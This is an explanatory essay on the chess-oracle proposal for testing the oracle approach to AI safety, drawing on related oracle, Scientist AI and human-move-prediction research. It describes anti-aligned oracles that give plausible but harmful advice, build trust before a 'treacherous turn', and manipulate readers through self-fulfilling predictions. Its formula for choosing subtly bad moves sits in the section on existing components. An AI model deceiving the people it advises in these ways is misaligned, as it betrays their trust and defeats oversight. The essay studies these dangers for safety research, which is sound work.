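# Chess as a testing ground for the oracle approach to AI safety

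## What is the oracle approach, and why test it with chess?

The oracle approach to AI safety is to build a powerful AI that can affect the world only by sending and receiving messages, typically by answering questions. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed studying this approach with chess programs that advise a much weaker player, the "advisee", during a game. Friendly oracles would be trained to help the advisee win, and anti-aligned oracles to make the advisee lose by giving harmful advice that looks reasonable. The advisee would know the odds of getting each kind but not which kind is advising. How well advisees cope would hint at how well people could cope with a superhuman machine whose goals they cannot check.

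Miller and colleagues are concerned with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a machine at or above human level across the full range of cognitive skills. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that once machines became capable enough we should "expect the machines to take control", and researchers almost entirely ignored the remark for half a century. It points to the problem now called AI alignment, which is making sure that such a machine's goals match human ones. Software developers normally work by trial and error, running their code and fixing what breaks. Miller and colleagues point out that this would be disastrous with an AGI that took control before anyone had got its goals right, since nobody could then fix anything.

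An oracle AI is allowed to send only messages of limited length, over a channel its makers control, until they have checked its goals. In the meantime, they might ask it how to cure cancer. If its goals turn out to be wrong, the hope is that it finds no way to do serious harm through its answers, partly because the people reading them do not fully trust them. *Chess as a testing ground for the oracle approach to AI safety* describes the approach as "only moderately promising", expected to work for a short time at best, and more likely to complement alignment research than to replace it. The paper's case for studying it anyway is that the stakes are enormous and alignment looks hard.

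The paper's first author is James D. Miller of Smith College. His three co-authors had written about oracles before: Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, Olle Häggström of Chalmers University of Technology, and Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper is dated 29 September 2020 and appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 6 October. A second version, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021), again with Armstrong as fourth author, appeared in the proceedings of AISafety 2021, an online workshop held at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in August 2021. It has a shorter background section on chess and makes the same claims.

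### Earlier work on oracles

Armstrong had examined the basic idea eight years earlier with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They reviewed methods of controlling an AI that acts only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined what he called the AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He hoped only that confinement might delay the harm a superintelligence could do while people benefit from it.

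Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, considered a much stricter case, proposed by Toby Ord, in which the AI can answer only yes or no and its operators reset it after every answer. In principle, an unfriendly AI might still do damage through its answers. Häggström left open whether it could in practice, because that depends on how well the AI can conceal that its answers are dishonest. The chess proposal would test nearly the same question by experiment.

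All these designs share a weakness, which Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. Even a perfectly confined AI can affect the world in one way, through its answers, because people act on what they read. An oracle with goals of its own could therefore choose an answer for its effect on what the reader does next, whether or not it is true.

Even without hostile goals, an oracle that is rewarded when its predictions come true, and has some freedom in how to word them, may well choose a wording that brings the prediction about. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking an oracle about future risks, where a self-fulfilling prophecy would be especially unwelcome because people want the warning so that they can prevent the harm.

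Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Occasionally, with some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone and passes it to an automatic judge. The judge waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle by how close it came. The authors call this an erasure. In every other case the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people see what it wrote. Let F be the quantity they are asking about, o the oracle's answer, and I an indicator that equals 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

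R = I × S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is a common choice. The factor I cancels every outcome in which somebody reads the answer, so the oracle does best by reporting E(F | erasure), the expected value of F given that the answer stays hidden. And if the answer stays hidden it cannot change F. Manipulating the reader earns nothing.

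To show the downside of this, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a public forecast, company number i makes a profit of 26 − i. When a forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. So if the oracle publicly predicts 6 for a company that would have made 6, the company makes 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the public ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its forecasts.

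The alternative is worse. An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts would do best to announce 10.5 for the same company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The forecast would be perfectly accurate, but announcing it would have raised the company's profit by three quarters.

The design works only for questions that the automatic judge can score. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody actually tests the treatment when an erasure happens. The design also requires that nobody respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle's best forecast would then account for the effects of people reading the second oracle's answer. The argument assumes that nothing can manipulate the judge. The variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* confines the erasures to the imagined world in which the system plans, so people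 can read every answer in the real world.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a simpler option, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its operators believe to be safe. This limits what the oracle can communicate, but it doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. If the oracle names the share that will rise most, people may buy it and make the prediction come true.

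Miller and colleagues think chess oracles could partly test the counterfactual design, and they would also like to learn how much the permitted length of a message matters. Armstrong and O'Rourke try to remove the oracle's reason to mislead, but the main chess experiment keeps that reason in a known share of cases and tests whether the person receiving the advice can still benefit from it.

### Where the idea stands in 2026

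The leading AI companies have mostly pursued agents that plan and act on their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known attempt to return to something like an oracle. They propose a "Scientist AI" that combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y. It has no lasting goals. They acknowledge that it resembles earlier AI oracles, and their defence against self-fulfilling predictions is similar to Armstrong and O'Rourke's, since users can ask for a forecast of a world in which the AI does not exist or has no effect. They want the system to speed up science, check the actions that riskier AI agents propose, and help researchers build smarter AI safely. They admit that a user could turn it back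 into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and feeding in the results.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, explains how this work differs from earlier research on oracles. That research mostly assumed a superintelligence already existed, with whatever goals it had, and looked for ways to contain it. Bengio and his co-authors want to train the oracle itself so that it is very unlikely to form preferences at all. A "disinterested" predictor has no stake in what its predictions bring about. To get one, they forbid any training signal that depends on the consequences of releasing an answer. They also record most human writing as claims that somebody made, so that the system treats a statement of someone's goals as evidence to explain rather than adopting those goals.

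Bengio and colleagues' central theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor by C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, among the predictors that training might start from. C is the largest factor by which training could increase such a share. The theorem is reassuring only to the extent that these numbers are small, which Bengio and colleagues support more with arguments than with measurements. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C stays low because training that takes no account of consequences doesn't favor such errors. The guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data, and they have not yet specified an algorithm for separating claims from facts.

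Doubts about the oracle approach remain. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, October 2026) models an oracle that gives public advice to a defender and an attacker whose interests are directly opposed. It proves that if the advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy, it also always lets the attacker work out his, provided he can compute whatever she can and can solve systems of linear equations. In one example, which needs no hard computation, a treasure lies in one of two places and two players each choose where to look, splitting it if both find it. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. If the oracle tells only the defender where it is, she expects three quarters. If it tells both players, her expected share falls back to half.

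In the chess proposal, the oracle speaks privately to one player, who cannot tell whose side it is on. In the treasure game, both players rightly trust the oracle, but it cannot help one without helping the other. Mattsson and colleagues also ask whether anybody could build such an oracle. If one group can make one, others presumably can too, so it would not stay single and isolated for long. They wonder why such a capable system would not act in the world directly, and they repeat the 2012 warning that isolation offers little safety when the AI's goals conflict with its users'. They also raise the problem of self-fulfilling advice, which they evidently considered unresolved after nine years of work on counterfactual designs.

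### Why chess

Nobody can yet run the ideal experiment, which would use an oracle that outclasses people at everything. But chess engines, programs that evaluate positions and choose moves, have long been better at chess than the best humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, and its successors have kept improving. An engine that strong can find things in a position that the player it advises cannot. "Chess as a testing ground for the oracle approach to AI safety" proposes using chess to reproduce this feature of a future AGI.

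Miller and colleagues suspected that they could produce oracles, both friendly and anti-aligned, with training similar to AlphaZero's. DeepMind announced AlphaZero in 2017. The program started with only the rules of chess and learned by self-play, which means playing against copies of itself. In a 100-game match it beat Stockfish, then the strongest engine, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Chess players measure strength by Elo rating. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score, which is the average result of a game when a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. AlphaZero averaged 0.64 per game, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points.

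Chess is also convenient for the experimenter because a strong engine can score every move the advisee made and every move the oracle suggested, which shows roughly how much a piece of bad advice hurt the advisee's position. The measure is rough because chess is too large to calculate in full. The Nalimov database, which the paper cites, gives perfect play for endings with at most six pieces on the board, and in fuller positions the engine's score is a very good estimate. Anyone judging an AGI's advice on curing cancer would have far less to go on.

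A chess player who falls for bad advice loses only a game. Miller and colleagues discuss training oracles for other tasks, such as designing a bridge in a simulation, where an anti-aligned oracle would look for a flaw that engineers cannot spot. Someone could use a record of such flaws to cause harm.

The last reason is more speculative. AlphaZero's mixture of aggression and patience struck chess players as alien, and many felt it had understood something about the game that everyone else had missed. The authors suggest that this makes it a better stand-in for an AGI than a program with a more human style, because people are less tempted to read human motives into it. They concede that the strangeness will wear off as players copy it. By 2020, top players already seemed to be pushing the h-pawn, on the edge of the board, more often.

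## How would the chess oracles be built, and what would they measure?

The experiment that Miller and colleagues describe needs four players, all AI programs: the advisee, its opponent, a friendly oracle and an anti-aligned one. The advisee gets one of the two oracles at random and keeps it for the whole game. Before every move, the oracle sends a message, and the advisee then chooses what to play. The oracles are stronger because they have more computing power.

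An oracle's message could be one suggested move, several moves, or moves with reasons. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so an oracle that names one of them conveys about five bits of information, as much as five answers to yes-or-no questions. A paragraph can carry far more information, which an oracle could use to explain a good move or to make a bad one sound convincing.

### Training the players

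Miller and colleagues would train the advisee and the two oracles together, using the kind of self-play that produced AlphaZero. The friendly oracle would learn which messages help the advisee win, the anti-aligned oracle would learn which ones make it lose, and the advisee would learn when to listen. They hope all three would learn strategies far better than people could devise directly. This training takes millions of games, so the first advisee has to be a machine. People could later replace it as advisee, and their games would train the oracles further.

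The opponent would train only by playing against itself and would not learn from its games against the advisee. An opponent that knew about the oracles could adapt its play to them. The oracles would then have to allow for that, which would make the game theory much more complicated. Miller and colleagues also think a separate opponent is more realistic, because people would probably begin by asking an AGI about the natural world rather than for help against a rival who knows they have an oracle.

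The advisee and the opponent should be equally strong without advice. The advisee would then have an expected score of 0.5 on its own, so a higher score with an oracle would show that the advice helped. The experimenters could train one chess program and copy it, but the copy that goes on to train with oracles will probably start to play differently even without advice. They would therefore have to play the two against each other without an oracle after the training, and adjust the programs' computing power until they were evenly matched. Miller and colleagues expect this to be straightforward.

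A harder problem may be that nothing in this kind of training forces a suggested move to mean "play this". A friendly oracle and a machine advisee could develop a private code, in which suggesting a move on one side of the board means "attack" and on the other side "defend". The advisee would score well, but a person who took its place could not use the advice.

### Measuring whether the advisee listens

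Miller and colleagues most want to know how low the chance of a friendly oracle must fall before the trained advisee ignores all advice. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for the oracle approach than one of 20%. They would choose odds at which always obeying the oracle does worse than always ignoring it, so the advisee can gain only by judging which advice to take. The 40% and 20% figures are illustrative, and the real threshold would presumably depend on the length of the messages and the gap in skill, so it would mean little without those details.

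To test whether advice has any effect, the experimenters could make the advisee commit to a move before it reads the oracle's message. It could then only keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposed, so a switch would show that it had listened. The test is less informative when the oracle proposes the move the advisee had already chosen. It also works poorly with messages that contain reasons, because an advisee that reads the reasons and spots a third, better move isn't allowed to play it. A player in a nearly lost position may follow any advice at all, so the experimenters would also track how the advisee rates its own chances.

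How the advisee decides matters as much as when it stops. The paper suggests that if the advisee's best strategy turned out to be following only advice it can understand, comprehensibility might be the key to dealing with an AGI oracle. The experiments would also vary the length of the messages and the gap in skill, and test how much it helps to let the advisee ask questions.

In another version, both kinds of oracle advise the same player, who doesn't know which oracle made which suggestion. The experimenters could add more anti-aligned oracles so that any one suggestion probably comes from one of them. Miller and colleagues are especially interested in letting the two oracles debate, with the player as audience or moderator. This resembles "AI safety via debate", a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in which AI systems argue against each other before a human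 judge. Researchers have since tried debating chess advisers.

The paper also suggests an oracle that is neither friendly nor fully hostile. Its only goal might be to have the opponent's queen captured at some point in the game. Such an oracle would often give good advice, because winning a queen usually helps, and would mislead the advisee only when the capture required giving up too much. That seems closer to what people fear from an AGI than an oracle that tries to make the advisee lose. The experiments might also produce something like the "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that behaves well until it no longer has to, such as a chess oracle that gives twenty good suggestions and then a ruinous one.

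### Why human advisees change the task

An oracle that advises a person needs to understand people as well as chess. To show why, Miller and colleagues start with a perfect player, an idea from Häggström's *Objective Truth versus Human Understanding in Mathematics and in Chess* (2007), which uses computer "oracles" in thought experiments. A perfect player knows whether each position is won, drawn or lost, and always finds a move that preserves that result. An advisee who trusts this oracle and follows its advice against a world-class human will almost certainly win. Miller and colleagues guess that the chance is 99%, but say the real figure could be anywhere from 90% to 99.9%.

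A perfect player can miss chances to beat people from drawn positions. Some of these positions are so easy to hold that a grandmaster will never go wrong, while others require the defender to find a series of difficult moves. The perfect player sees them all as draws, so it has no reason to prefer the difficult ones. An oracle can learn which positions people find hard only by playing against them or studying their games. Miller and colleagues think this limitation starts to matter well below perfect play, at about the level of AlphaZero or Stockfish.

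The anti-aligned oracle has more to learn. It has to recommend a bad move at some point, but if the move is obviously bad, the advisee will stop listening. It needs moves that look good at first and turn out to be bad a few moves later. Because the opponent is no stronger than the advisee, the flaw has to be hard to see in advance but easy to exploit once it appears. If the opponent misses it, the advisee may notice the missed chance and never trust the oracle again. Building trust with good moves is risky too, because the advisee may reach such a strong position that it can win without further help.

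A friendly oracle has the opposite problem, because the best move can look foreign or wrong to a person. Miller and colleagues point to John Nunn's study of endgames that computers have solved, where perfect play sometimes looks weird. So a friendly oracle's moves may need to look strong as well as be strong, and it could end up recommending the second-best move because the advisee would reject the best. It also can't prove its good intentions by stating them, since an anti-aligned oracle can send the same message.

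### Which parts exist now

Programs that predict human moves have improved considerably since the proposal. Miller and colleagues cite Maia, which Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2020. It adapts AlphaZero's approach to predict what a person would play, and it had some success at predicting serious mistakes. Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on games from a different rating band. Its successor, Maia-2, is a single network that takes both players' rating categories as input. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes Maia-2's objective as matching human play at a given level, including the mistakes.

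*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a program trained on 91 million online games. Allie treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats a text. Besides the next move, it predicts how long a person would think and when they would resign. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and tested it against earlier programs on 884,049 positions from fast games, excluding moves made with under 30 seconds left. Maia predicted the human move 51.6% of the time, Maia-2 52.0%, Allie 55.7% and Maia-3 57.1%. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) introduced a model that also takes the clock into account. On a newer test set, it beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points when players were very short of time.

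Predictors like these would make a crude anti-aligned oracle easy to build. For each legal move m, let p(m) be the predicted probability that a player of the advisee's rating would choose it, and d(m) the expected score that the move throws away. The oracle could recommend the move with the highest

p(m) × d(m).

A natural-looking move with p = 0.3 and d = 0.2 scores 0.06. A blunder with p = 0.01 and d = 0.9 scores 0.009, so the oracle would pick the subtler mistake. The weak point is p, which describes what people play on their own, while the oracle needs an estimate of what they will accept from an adviser they distrust. Only games with advice could provide that estimate. A fixed formula also ignores how one suggestion affects trust in the next, which Miller and colleagues want the oracle to learn through training.

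Allie would also help match a human advisee with an equally strong opponent. In 7,483 games against 2,412 people, Zhang and colleagues found that its strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 Elo points. The version that achieved this searches further ahead in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. Without search, Allie scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400, so imitation alone would not be enough for experiments with experts.

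The best evidence that an engine can exploit human weaknesses comes from odds chess, in which the stronger side starts without some of its pieces. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, to play people at a handicap. One version, LeelaQueenOdds, starts without its queen. It would lose against perfect play, so it can win only if its human opponents make mistakes.

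To train such networks, the developers have an engine play a piece or more down against a network that imitates people. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, a forum thread from December 2025, Kaufman puts the number of training games at between 100,000 and 500,000 per network. The number is manageable because they start from an existing strong network. Another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, says in the same thread that the two sides never swap colours, so the network learns handicap play for one side and human play for the other. It can then look for moves that people are likely to miss.

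They also had to change how the engine searches. An ordinary search spends more and more of its time on the opponent's best replies, so it soon finds the answer to each of its own traps and stops setting them. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, fixes this by freezing the search's picture of the opponent early. Once the search has tried replies in a position N times, it stops updating how often it tries each one. If it had tried reply a on n(a) of those occasions, it goes on choosing that reply with probability

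P(a) = n(a) / N.

Suppose the only good reply to a trap came up in 2 of the first 10 tries. However long the engine searches, it keeps the probability of that reply at one in five. Joshi tested this method by having the engine play without a queen against a fixed opponent. With ordinary search, the engine won 35% of games when it examined 800 positions per move and 25% when it examined 20,000. With the reply probabilities frozen, its win rate rose from 58% to 82% over the same increase in search.

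Leela has beaten strong human players despite starting with less material. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports an unofficial match in which the engine gave grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman a knight and still won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a $300 prize that Larry Kaufman offered to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 fast games. The engine played without its queen and the human without one knight. The engine scored over 86% in the first 300 games. Even after Kaufman allowed an extra second per move, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize, by 20 to 14. Kaufman is sure that the engine would do noticeably worse with every extra minute on the clock.

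This is the skill that Häggström's perfect player lacks. An anti-aligned oracle would also need to persuade people to play bad moves, whereas the odds engine makes its own moves and waits for people to err. The effect of the clock also suggests that a chess oracle experiment with very fast games would make people look more helpless than they are.

### Oracles that give reasons

Messages with reasons were the least practical part of the design in 2020, when strong engines could not explain their moves and language models played badly. In October 2026, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) made such messages much more practical. The paper connected a Leela network to a small language model and called the result QUEEN. In training, the model picks three promising moves and explains the position after each. Another language model combines these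 explanations into an account of the original position, and QUEEN learns to produce such an account directly. After seven rounds, its estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster on the same online scale. The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071.

QUEEN's explanations are weaker than its moves. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6% of the time, but the whole line it gave in support was free of mistakes only 68.8% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, scored QUEEN's use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5 and its own 3.61. So an advisee who rejected every suggestion with a flawed explanation would reject a lot of good advice from a friendly oracle.

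Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether QUEEN simply copies the Leela network's choice and makes up a reason for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time. This is evidence against plain copying, but it doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the choice, since a model can choose a move independently and still give an explanation that doesn't reflect how it chose.

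Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, tested explanations more directly on 200 endgame puzzles, using older and weaker language models. She removed every mention of the move from an explanation and asked a model to work out which move it supported. GPT-4.1-mini recovered the move it had chosen 38–40% of the time, but the correct move only 6–9% of the time. Two other models recovered GPT-4.1-mini's chosen move less than 10% of the time. In a test with 50 puzzles, those two models did little better with the censored explanations than with the position alone.

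Her most worrying result for a machine advisee comes from giving a model an explanation written for a different puzzle. The model ranked the correct move among its top three in 42% of puzzles with no explanation, but in 26% with a short, irrelevant one. An irrelevant explanation in the style of a calculation lowered the rate from 40% to 22%. Nobody designed these explanations to deceive, so an anti-aligned oracle that could choose its words would presumably do more damage.

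Honest explanations can help. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had a language model turn an engine's plan into a short text and measured how well people played with it. They scored each attempt by 30 students by the winning chances in the final position. At each of the opponent's turns, they tried up to three strong replies and continued with the one the student handled worst. The average score was 0.437 without help, 0.513 with the model's text and 0.531 with a solution from a chess book, while perfect play would have scored 0.722. When the opponent made only the engine's preferred reply, the model's text did better than the book, by 0.604 to 0.573. The text seems to have conveyed the main plan well but prepared people less well for unexpected replies.

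On a separate set of 100 puzzles, the score of OpenAI's o3 model rose from 0.622 to 0.813 when it was given a text, and to 0.851 when the text had first been criticised and revised in another step. A list of relevant concepts, such as "fork", made no real difference. An oracle allowed to give only general hints could therefore be safer but close to useless, at least in tactical positions. Cui and colleagues gave their players only sincere advice, so the players' gains show how much a friendly oracle could help someone who already trusts it.

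Most of the components therefore exist, but it is uncertain whether training them together would work. The odds networks suggest that a team could start from existing programs instead of repeating AlphaZero's 44 million games. But the odds networks learned against a fixed imitation of human play. In the chess oracle design, the advisee and both oracles keep changing in response to one another, and they might not settle on strategies worth studying.

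### Other tasks, and what worried the authors

Miller and colleagues would like to try several kinds of task, because a finding that held only in chess would be weak evidence about AGI. They could easily extend the work to Go and variants of chess, but they expect to learn more from games that involve chance or hidden information.

The paper's simplest alternative to chess has no opponent. The advisee picks the inputs to a mathematical function and receives the output as its payoff. If the advisee can easily calculate the output, a hostile oracle can only waste a little of its time. If it can do so only for some inputs, a friendly oracle would probably look for the best solution among those. The problem is more interesting when the advisee can only estimate the output. The estimate might be good enough to justify following a suggestion from a random source, but the oracle is an expert that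 wants either to help or to harm. The true payoff is therefore probably much better or much worse than the estimate, and the advisee has to weigh those possibilities by how likely each type of oracle is.

In the bridge task, the advisee looks for the cheapest design that survives a given stress. The authors worry that criminals could trick real builders into using a design with the oracle's hidden flaw, or that an engineer could unknowingly build from a mislabelled file. They compare this with research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. In the worst case they imagine, the advisee is designing beneficial organisms and the oracle is looking for deadly ones that appear beneficial. They suggest that it may sometimes be best to erase an anti-aligned oracle's strategies before any person sees them, though this would also erase much of what the experiment was meant to teach.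 Knowing how to train such oracles could also help people who want to cause harm. The authors respond that if others are going to build them anyway, it is useful to have practised detecting them.

"Chess as a Testing Ground for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety" acknowledges that chess oracles offer no useful training against an AGI that could "hack its human controllers' brains" and make them act against their own interests. A chess oracle can mislead a player about a position without impairing the player's judgement.

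The 2021 workshop version drops the bridge task and the separate sections on limitations and dangers. Miller and colleagues replaced them with a short summary, in which they state that the oracle approach is less likely to be useful for AGI if people can't make reasonable use of the oracles to improve their chess. Both versions include a warning in the conclusion that developers who outsmart a chess oracle might wrongly believe they could safely handle a powerful AGI.

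## When is advice from a possibly hostile adviser worth following?

Let p be the probability that the oracle is friendly. Suppose the advisee has an expected score of v on its own, following a friendly oracle raises this by g, and following an anti-aligned oracle lowers it by l. Always following then gives an expected score of

p(v + g) + (1 − p)(v − l).

This beats v when pg is greater than (1 − p)l, or in other words when

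p > l / (l + g).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is one half if hostile advice does as much harm as friendly advice does good, and three quarters if hostile advice does three times as much harm.

If the oracle is far stronger than both players and the advisee plays every move it suggests, the advisee will win nearly every game with a friendly oracle and lose nearly every game with an anti-aligned one. Between equal players, the advisee's expected score without advice (v) is 0.5, so the gain from a friendly oracle (g) and the loss from an anti-aligned one (l) are both close to 0.5. Following the advice therefore breaks even when the probability that the oracle is friendly is about one half.

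The formula also applies to an advisee who accepts only some of the advice, with g and l measuring the benefit and harm of that policy. Rejecting suspicious moves lowers l but probably lowers g too, so it helps only if it cuts l by a larger proportion than g. To gain from an oracle that is friendly 40% of the time, the advisee needs a policy whose benefit is more than 1.5 times its harm. At 20%, the benefit has to be more than four times the harm.

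### What a few good moves are worth

An estimate of g comes from research on cheating. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had the chess engine Stockfish play both White and Black at an Elo rating of 1500, the level of a player past the beginner stage. A full-strength copy, rated 3190, watched the game and could replace a limited number of White's moves with its own, which White always accepted. Each average score comes from a million games.

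White scored 0.515 without help, slightly above half because White moves first. One strong move at a random point in the game did not improve the score (0.512), and five at random points raised it only to 0.585. Help was much more effective when the helper chose when to give it. Under a simple rule, the helper intervened when its own move beat the weak engine's likely move by a set margin, and a single move raised the score to 0.656. A better rule compared the gain from helping now with an estimate, learned from 100,000 recorded games, of the best gain still to come. With that rule, White scored 0.705 with one move and 0.822 with two.

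From these scores, g is 0.19 for one move and 0.307 for two. Keren tested no hostile adviser, so there is no figure for l. If hostile advice always lost the game, l would equal v, and the break-even probability would be 0.515/0.705 = 0.73 with one move and 0.515/0.822 = 0.63 with two.

That assumption is too pessimistic for a single bad move, because the opponent still has to exploit it. Keren also looked at games between people rated 1500–1520 on Lichess. From positions worth 0.75 to White at move 30, the engines averaged 0.81 and the people 0.64. Keren therefore suggests taking about 0.08 off the engine results, which would put a person with one well-timed move at about 0.63. Now suppose one bad suggestion leaves a person in a position worth 0.25 at move 30, and the opponent wastes as much of an advantage as the people in Keren's sample did. The person would still average about 0.36. Bad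 advice would then lose 0.15 and good advice could gain 0.12, so the break-even probability is about 0.56.

### Nearly lost positions

A chess score cannot fall below zero, so the loss from hostile advice, l, can never be larger than the advisee's expected score without advice, v. Suppose an advisee in a bad position has a v of 0.05, and friendly advice would raise this to 0.35. Even if hostile advice always loses the game, the advisee breaks even when the probability that the oracle is friendly is 0.05/0.35, or one in seven. The advisee should therefore follow an oracle that is nearly six times as likely to be hostile as friendly, even if the advisee cannot judge the advice.

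Miller and colleagues want to exclude cases where the advisee is losing so badly that it follows advice blindly, because these would teach nothing about judging advice. They suggest tracking how the advisee rates its chances, and also using a modified form of Go in which the player tries to maximise the final margin instead of the chance of winning. A bad position in this game can always get worse, so the advisee would almost never follow advice blindly.

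In a nearly won position, where the advisee's expected score without advice is 0.95, friendly advice can add at most 0.05. If hostile advice always loses, the advisee has to be at least 95% sure that the oracle is friendly before following it.

### One prize behind N doors

The 2020 version of the proposal includes a simpler game in which the advisee cannot evaluate the advice at all. A prize is behind one of N doors, the oracle knows which, and the advisee may open one door. A random guess wins with probability 1/N. A friendly oracle names the right door, and an anti-aligned one always names an empty door. If the oracle is friendly with probability p, following its advice wins with probability p, so following is the better choice when p exceeds 1/N. With ten doors, any chance of friendliness above 10% is enough, because following a hostile oracle gives up only the 10% chance of guessing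 right.

When p is below 1/N, an anti-aligned oracle that always named an empty door would be giving useful information, since the advisee could avoid that door. With ten doors and p at 5%, each of the other nine would hold the prize with probability 0.95/9, or 10.6%. The oracle does better to name the prize door occasionally. If it does so with probability q, the named door holds the prize with probability p + (1 − p)q. Setting this equal to 1/N gives

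q = (1/N − p) / (1 − p),

which is about 5.3% in the example. The named door is then exactly as likely as any other to hold the prize. The advice carries no information, and a friendly oracle's honest suggestion is wasted too.

When the oracle is certainly hostile, p is 0 and q is 1/N, so it names a door at random. This agrees with a standard result in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), a lecture on messages that don't directly affect payoffs. If the sender's and receiver's interests are exactly opposed, every equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as meaningless messages would.

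### Two prizes, and then a trap

A friendly oracle would benefit from proving that it is friendly. Game theorists call a set of strategies an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own. In a separating equilibrium, friendly and hostile advisers act differently, so the advisee learns which type it has. In a pooling equilibrium, they act alike, so the advisee learns nothing about the type. Miller and colleagues illustrate separation with the perhaps apocryphal story of Scaevola, a Roman prisoner who let his hand burn in a fire to show an enemy king what kind of men Rome could send to kill him. The act was convincing because few people would have done it, whereas anybody could have made the threat.

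In the paper's main example, the advisee must open two doors in turn and keeps whatever is behind them. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. Before each choice, the oracle suggests a door. Miller and colleagues argue that, unless p is too low, a friendly oracle will name the great prize first and the advisee will open that door. If the prize is there, the advisee also trusts the second suggestion. If not, it ignores the second suggestion.

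The paper gives no numbers, so this example assumes ten doors, two of which hide prizes of 100 and 10, and an advisee who opens two doors. If an anti-aligned oracle copies the friendly one, the advisee collects 100, trusts the next suggestion and opens an empty door, for a total of 100. If the oracle names an empty door first, the advisee stops listening and opens one of the other nine at random, for an average of 110/9, or 12.2. The anti-aligned oracle much prefers the second outcome, so it doesn't copy, and finding the great prize therefore proves that the oracle is friendly. Opening two doors at random would bring the advisee 22 on average, and following the first suggestion beats that when p, the probability that the oracle is friendly, is above 10%.

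Now add a trap behind one of the empty doors, which costs the advisee 1,000 if it is the second door opened and does nothing if it is the first. An anti-aligned oracle that copies the friendly one hands over 100 and then sends the trusting advisee into the trap, for a total of −900. If it names an empty door first, the advisee picks among the other nine at random and gets (110 − 1,000)/9 on average, about −99. Copying is now far better for the oracle, so the first prize proves nothing. With a trap of cost T, copying pays when

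100 − T < (110 − T)/9,

which means that separation fails once T is more than about 99.

If every anti-aligned oracle copies an aligned one's first suggestion, winning the first prize doesn't make the advisee any surer that its oracle is aligned. A random second door is worth −110 on average, the small prize 10 and the trap −1,000, so g is 120, l is 890 and the break-even probability is 88%. If the advisee is less sure than that, it should ignore the second suggestion. But if the advisee always ignored it, an anti-aligned oracle that copied would have given away 100 and gained nothing, so it would do better to copy only some of the time.

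The advisee also has a trick that the paper doesn't discuss. If it knows that both types of oracle name the great prize first, it can open some other door while the trap is harmless, then come back for the prize. An anti-aligned oracle that expected this would name the trapped door first.

Good advice proves friendliness only if a hostile adviser would lose more by giving it than it would gain from the later betrayal. In both games, the anti-aligned oracle loses 100 by copying. Without the trap, it gains only 12.2 from the betrayal, which is what the advisee would otherwise have expected from the second door. With the trap, it gains about 901.

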